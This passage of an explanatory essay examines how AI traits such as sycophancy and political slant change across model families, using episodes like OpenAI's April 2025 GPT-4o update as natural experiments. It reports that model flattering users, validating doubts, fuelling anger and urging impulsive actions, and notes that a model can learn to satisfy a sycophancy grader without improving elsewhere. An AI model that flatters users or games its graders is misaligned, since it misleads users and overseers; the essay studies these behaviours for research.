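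Shang and colleagues designed this check because models from separate lines can have similar knowledge when their training data overlap. It relies partly on behaviour, but the behaviour has to match a measured change in the weights. The test needs the weights of both models, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed line such as OpenAI's. It also detects only fine-tuning, so it can miss a distilled student, which may have inherited many habits through its teacher's answers but none of its weights.

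Subliminal learning could be used to test whether two models are related, though nobody appears to have tried it. A researcher could give one model a preference, train the other on numbers the first generates, and compare the result with transfers between models of known ancestry. Unlike Wu and colleagues' tree, this test would not require the two models to behave alike at the start. It would need many runs, because 19% of the transfers between models with different starting weights and data order also succeeded in the Pythia experiments. It would also work only for models the researcher can fine-tune.

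## Changes in deployment incentives as natural experiments

Only OpenAI could retrain its models without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins still appeared. Outsiders have to wait until something changes what models get rewarded for, such as a new law, a new way of ranking models, or a company's response to complaints. Economists call such an event a *natural experiment* if it affects some cases and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The unaffected cases then suggest what would have happened to the affected ones without the event.

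Suppose that users suddenly turn against flattery. Each process predicts a different response:

| Process | Use and descendants | Flattery within each family |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Move to families that already flattered little | Stays the same |
| Attraction | Need not move | Holds, or returns after a temporary fall |
| Developer-directed change | Need not move | Falls at each family's next release |

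The timing of a change also helps identify its cause. Users can switch assistants within days and a company can change its system prompt overnight, but changes from retraining appear only with a new version.

The prediction for attraction assumes that the new incentive does not affect training. If a company trains on its users' ratings and users start to rate flattery lower, the next round of training will pull the assistant towards less flattery than before, which means the attractor has moved.

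### Splitting share change from change within families

In a hypothetical market with two equally used model families, one agrees with wrong claims at a rate of 0.2 and the other at a rate of 0.6, so the average is 0.4. If the first family's share grows to 75%, the average falls to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the shares stay equal and both developers lower their rates by 0.1, the average is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.3. A survey of random conversations would find the same drop in both cases, so telling them apart requires each family's share and rate.

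Let *s*ᵢ be family *i*'s share of use and *z*ᵢ its trait value, with a prime for the later date. Then

**change in the average = Σ (sᵢ′ − sᵢ) zᵢ + Σ sᵢ′ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)**

The first sum is the effect of users moving between families, and the second is the effect of change within them. This is the Price equation again, with growth in share of use as fitness.

As with the Price equation, when users switch families and a developer changes its model over the same period, the split between the two effects depends on their order. If the first family's share grows to 75% and the other family's developer also cuts its rate from 0.6 to 0.4, the average falls by 0.15. Switching accounts for 0.10 of this fall if it came first and 0.05 if the cut came first. Researchers who know the order of events should use it in the calculation, and others should report both results.

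A shift in shares may also have a cause other than the trait. The family that flatters little may have gained users because its price fell, in which case low flattery spread by hitchhiking on the lower price.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, ChatGPT users received a new version of GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

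In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account of 2 May explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

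A small change in the reward weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on users' ratings. The frank answer wins by 0.13 if the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, but the flattering answer wins by 0.01 if they make up 30%.

The update then did well in OpenAI's usual offline tests and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the users' response.

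User approval thus favored flattery twice. During training, it was a reward that selected among answers, which changed the model itself. At release, it was a reason to select the trained model over the existing version, which OpenAI could have kept. Neither kind of selection required anyone to switch from one company's assistant to another's.

How to classify the rollback depends on the unit. If we count ChatGPT as one family, its trait value rose and fell within a week, entirely through change within the family. If we count versions, the flattering version's share of GPT-4o use in ChatGPT went from almost zero to 100% and back, and the rollback changed only the versions' shares. Only the new system prompt changed how a given version behaved. The retirement of the Nerdy personality can be classified in two ways for the same reason.

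The episode provides little evidence about selection by users, because the flattering version was fully deployed for only about three days. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the episode includes the number of people who left or joined. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. These users had a reason to switch, but their comments don't show how many did.

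### Flattery in later models

OpenAI also changed its training by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

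Sycophancy fell at the next major release after OpenAI changed its aims, which fits developer-directed change. GPT-5 was compared with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn, so the improvement came on top of the rollback. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, and a model can learn to score well with a particular grader without improving as much elsewhere.

An independent test supports the direction of the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that in the chat interface, GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. User pressure was also mixed. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an announcement that the company was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", because users had found it too formal. OpenAI said its internal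 tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

Flattery also fell in a model family that wasn't part of the episode. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, and the first and last don't differ significantly. So flattery can rise in one generation and fall back in the next without a public rollback. The fall may be due to an attractor near 1.45, a correction by Google, or a response to the public criticism that OpenAI faced, but three generations are too few to tell.

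There is little sign of a response across the whole market. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and counted the arguments for and against the user's initial leaning. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. Since 2024, the trend by release date has been slightly upward but not statistically significant (p = 0.136). However, the count measures one-sided advice, and a model could stop praising its users without changing the balance of its arguments.

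Newer OpenAI models still flatter users. *FIGS* (2026) scored conversations with several current models and found 50 sycophantic failures of the highest severity for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12 for GPT-6 Astra and 81 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol also most often broke the rule against giving in to pressure, in 178 conversations. The difference between the two OpenAI models is at least as large as one would expect from a deliberate correction, but the test did not include GPT-5, so it can't show whether the trait returned after 2025.

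Attraction would predict that flattery returns if OpenAI stopped rewarding frankness, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) offers some reason to expect this. It measured sycophancy at each stage of training in families of open models and found that sycophancy rose from the base model to the final one in every family. In two of them, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase came before the stage that trains on preferences between answers, which added 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3 and nothing for SmolLM3. If commercial training works similarly, removing the thumbs-up signal would remove only one source of flattery.

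User preferences could also return a trait to its old level. Conlon and Schwardmann had participants chat with either an ordinary assistant or one prompted to be more sycophantic, without telling them which. Participants found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a marginally significant difference. The researchers suggest that companies may already have matched the level of flattery users like best. If so, users would dislike a change in either direction, and selection could return flattery to its old level just as an attractor would. But the result conflicts with OpenAI's A/B tests, in which users liked the flattering update, so it is unclear whether users push a particular model toward more or less flattery.

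### The US order on political slant

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke" AI in the federal government. According to *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), the order makes federal funding conditional on "politically neutral" systems and forbids agencies to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas. On paper this is a selection rule, because it governs which models agencies buy. If it works only by selection, agencies will switch to models that were already neutral, and the models themselves won't change. If companies want the contracts, however, they will retrain or re-instruct their models. To measure the share term, researchers would need to know how much agencies used each model before and after the order.

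Before the order, the trend was mostly to the left. *POW* (2025) placed 27 models on a political map and found that later models from most providers were more left-leaning and liberal by default than earlier ones, although they would also express a wider range of views. If the slant merely stopped growing after July 2025, that could therefore be an effect of the order. A more balanced model isn't necessarily an effect of the order, since Gemini had already widened its range by version 2.0.

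Nearly a year after the order, most assistants still leaned left. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen political questions to several models for the *Washington Post*. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90%. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still took wholly left-leaning positions more often than wholly right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built with conservative principles, did the same by a ratio of 12 to 1.

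Grok and Arya are the most interesting cases for attraction, because their developers wanted the opposite slant. Shared training text could have pulled them to the left anyway. Arya could also have inherited a left slant if Gab started from another developer's model.

Schaul's results can't show what the order changed. He took his questions from a study that Stanford and Dartmouth researchers published before the order. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that people in that study judged the slant of 24 models. All of the models seemed to lean left at least slightly. But that study allowed longer answers, whereas Schaul limited them to 30 words and a reporter scored them. A model that would present both sides in 200 words may have room for only one in 30, so the changes to the test could account for any difference between the two sets of results.

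*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses the same test for models released before and after the order. The test scores tone and helpfulness separately, based on how consistent each is across paired requests from opposite political camps. The averages of the two scores are below. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out about two weeks after the order, too soon for it to have had much influence on their training.

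| Company | Trained before the order | Later model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 64.7% | GPT-5.5: 57.2% | −7.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 44.4% | Claude Opus 4.7: 51.8% | +7.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 56.6% | −6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 50.5% | Grok 4.3: 48.4% | −2.1 |

If every company had retrained its models to satisfy the order, the scores should have risen together, but three of the four fell. The comparison is fragile, though, because ordinary variation between releases is larger than any change in the table. OpenAI's score dropped as low as 40.6% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and if the comparison had started from GPT-4.1 (47.2%), the score would have risen by 10 points instead of falling by 7.5. A consistent model is also not necessarily neutral, because it could treat both camps with equal courtesy and still recommend the policies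 of one.

### Comparing with families the change did not reach

All the companies in the table are American and had reason to care about the order. A better estimate would subtract the change in families that had no such reason. If a slant score fell from 0.50 to 0.40 in American families and from 0.48 to 0.44 in French and Chinese ones, the estimated effect of the order would be −0.10 − (−0.04) = −0.06. This method, called *difference in differences*, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the order. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the order, but not whether they would have continued to without it.

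A study will underestimate a new rule's effect if companies start changing their models before the baseline is measured. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (Value the Markets) reported that the order still faced a study period before it entered official procurement rules. Some companies may have adjusted their models as soon as Trump signed it, or earlier if they expected it. If a company makes half of a 0.10 change before the baseline measurement, the study will find a change of only 0.05. The baseline should therefore come from before the first public sign of a new rule.

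Such baselines are hard to obtain later because chatbots change often, and researchers typically can't go back to see what a chatbot would have answered last month (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie Endowment recommends asking the models a wide range of questions every day or week. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) did this with 12 models and over 12,000 questions for more than 100 days, but it covered the 2024 election season, well before the order. Baselines are easier to recover for open models, because anyone who kept the old weights can test them again.

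Upgrades that coincide with a change in incentives are a further threat. A new release brings new data, a new reward mix and often a new way of reasoning, any of which can shift a trait. A model may also change while keeping the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared its own tests of GPT-5 and GPT-4o through the API, the interface for programmers, with tests from two months earlier. The results for GPT-5 had reversed completely, while those for GPT-4o were roughly the same. A study that measured GPT-5 only on those two dates could have attributed the reversal to an event between them. Researchers should use dated version names where companies offer them, and measure several times before and after the event.

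System prompts can change a trait without any training. In *FIGS*, a prompt that emphasised facts lowered the rate of sycophantic failures for every model. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* mentions a leaked instruction that told Grok to avoid "woke" answers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from the chat interface with answers from the API, which usually lacks the company's chat prompt. Testing both is a good way to separate the effects of prompts from those of training. If flattery falls in the chat interface but not in the API, the company probably changed its instructions, and a successor trained from the same weights could flatter as much as before.

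Finally, there are very few model families to compare. Conlon and Schwardmann covered eight companies, five of them American. Even if the five American companies showed the five largest shifts after the order, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 56, or 1.8%, if all eight were equally likely to shift. For an event at one company, such as OpenAI's rollback, the probability that the company would show the largest shift by chance is one in eight. Testing more models from each company helps less than it might seem, because those models share a developer. The event may also affect the comparison group. If a Chinese company trains on ChatGPT's answers, its models will pick up part of any change in ChatGPT, and the estimated effect will be too small.

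### A leaderboard rule and a companion rule

Chatbot Arena, the website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, introduced an adjustment called *style control* in 2024. Voters tend to favour long answers with a lot of formatting, and style control estimates how much of a model's success comes from this. In a simplified form with one style feature,

**log odds that A beats B = (a_A − a_B) + c · (x_A − x_B)**

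where *a* is a model's strength, *x* is the length of its answer and *c* is the advantage that length brings. Suppose a wordy model beats an equally capable rival in 60% of votes, only because its answers are longer. Without the adjustment it leads by about 70 points on Arena's scale. With it, the two are level.

Arena's style control is a promising natural experiment because it changes the ranking without changing the votes. A company that picks its releases by their adjusted Arena rank no longer gains from long answers, but training on human votes still favors them. If new models write shorter answers after the change, the leaderboard had probably been selecting for length. If their answers stay long, training on raters' preferences is probably recreating the trait.

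Researchers could compare length with habits that the adjustment does not correct for, such as a favourite metaphor, within the same models. Each family would provide its own comparison, so having few families would matter less. The change has no sharp date, however, because the unadjusted ranking remained available and companies could choose which ranking to pursue.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, target a different trait, the tendency of companion chatbots to encourage emotional dependence. A company can respond by withdrawing its companion service, which moves users elsewhere, or by changing how the service behaves. Since it may change the service only in China, researchers could test the service with the same conversations inside and outside the country. A difference that appears only after July would suggest that the rules caused it, while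 a decline in the trait in both places could result from a general upgrade.

OpenAI's models are a useful comparison because the company doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October 2025 reduced undesirable answers to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI found that the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse on mental health than the October version, though still better than the August one. On OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, where higher is better, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.952 and GPT-5.3 Instant 0.992. All these changes came before the Chinese rules, which don't cover these models. If Chinese AI companions also became less prone to encourage dependence after July 2026, some of that improvement might have happened without the rules.
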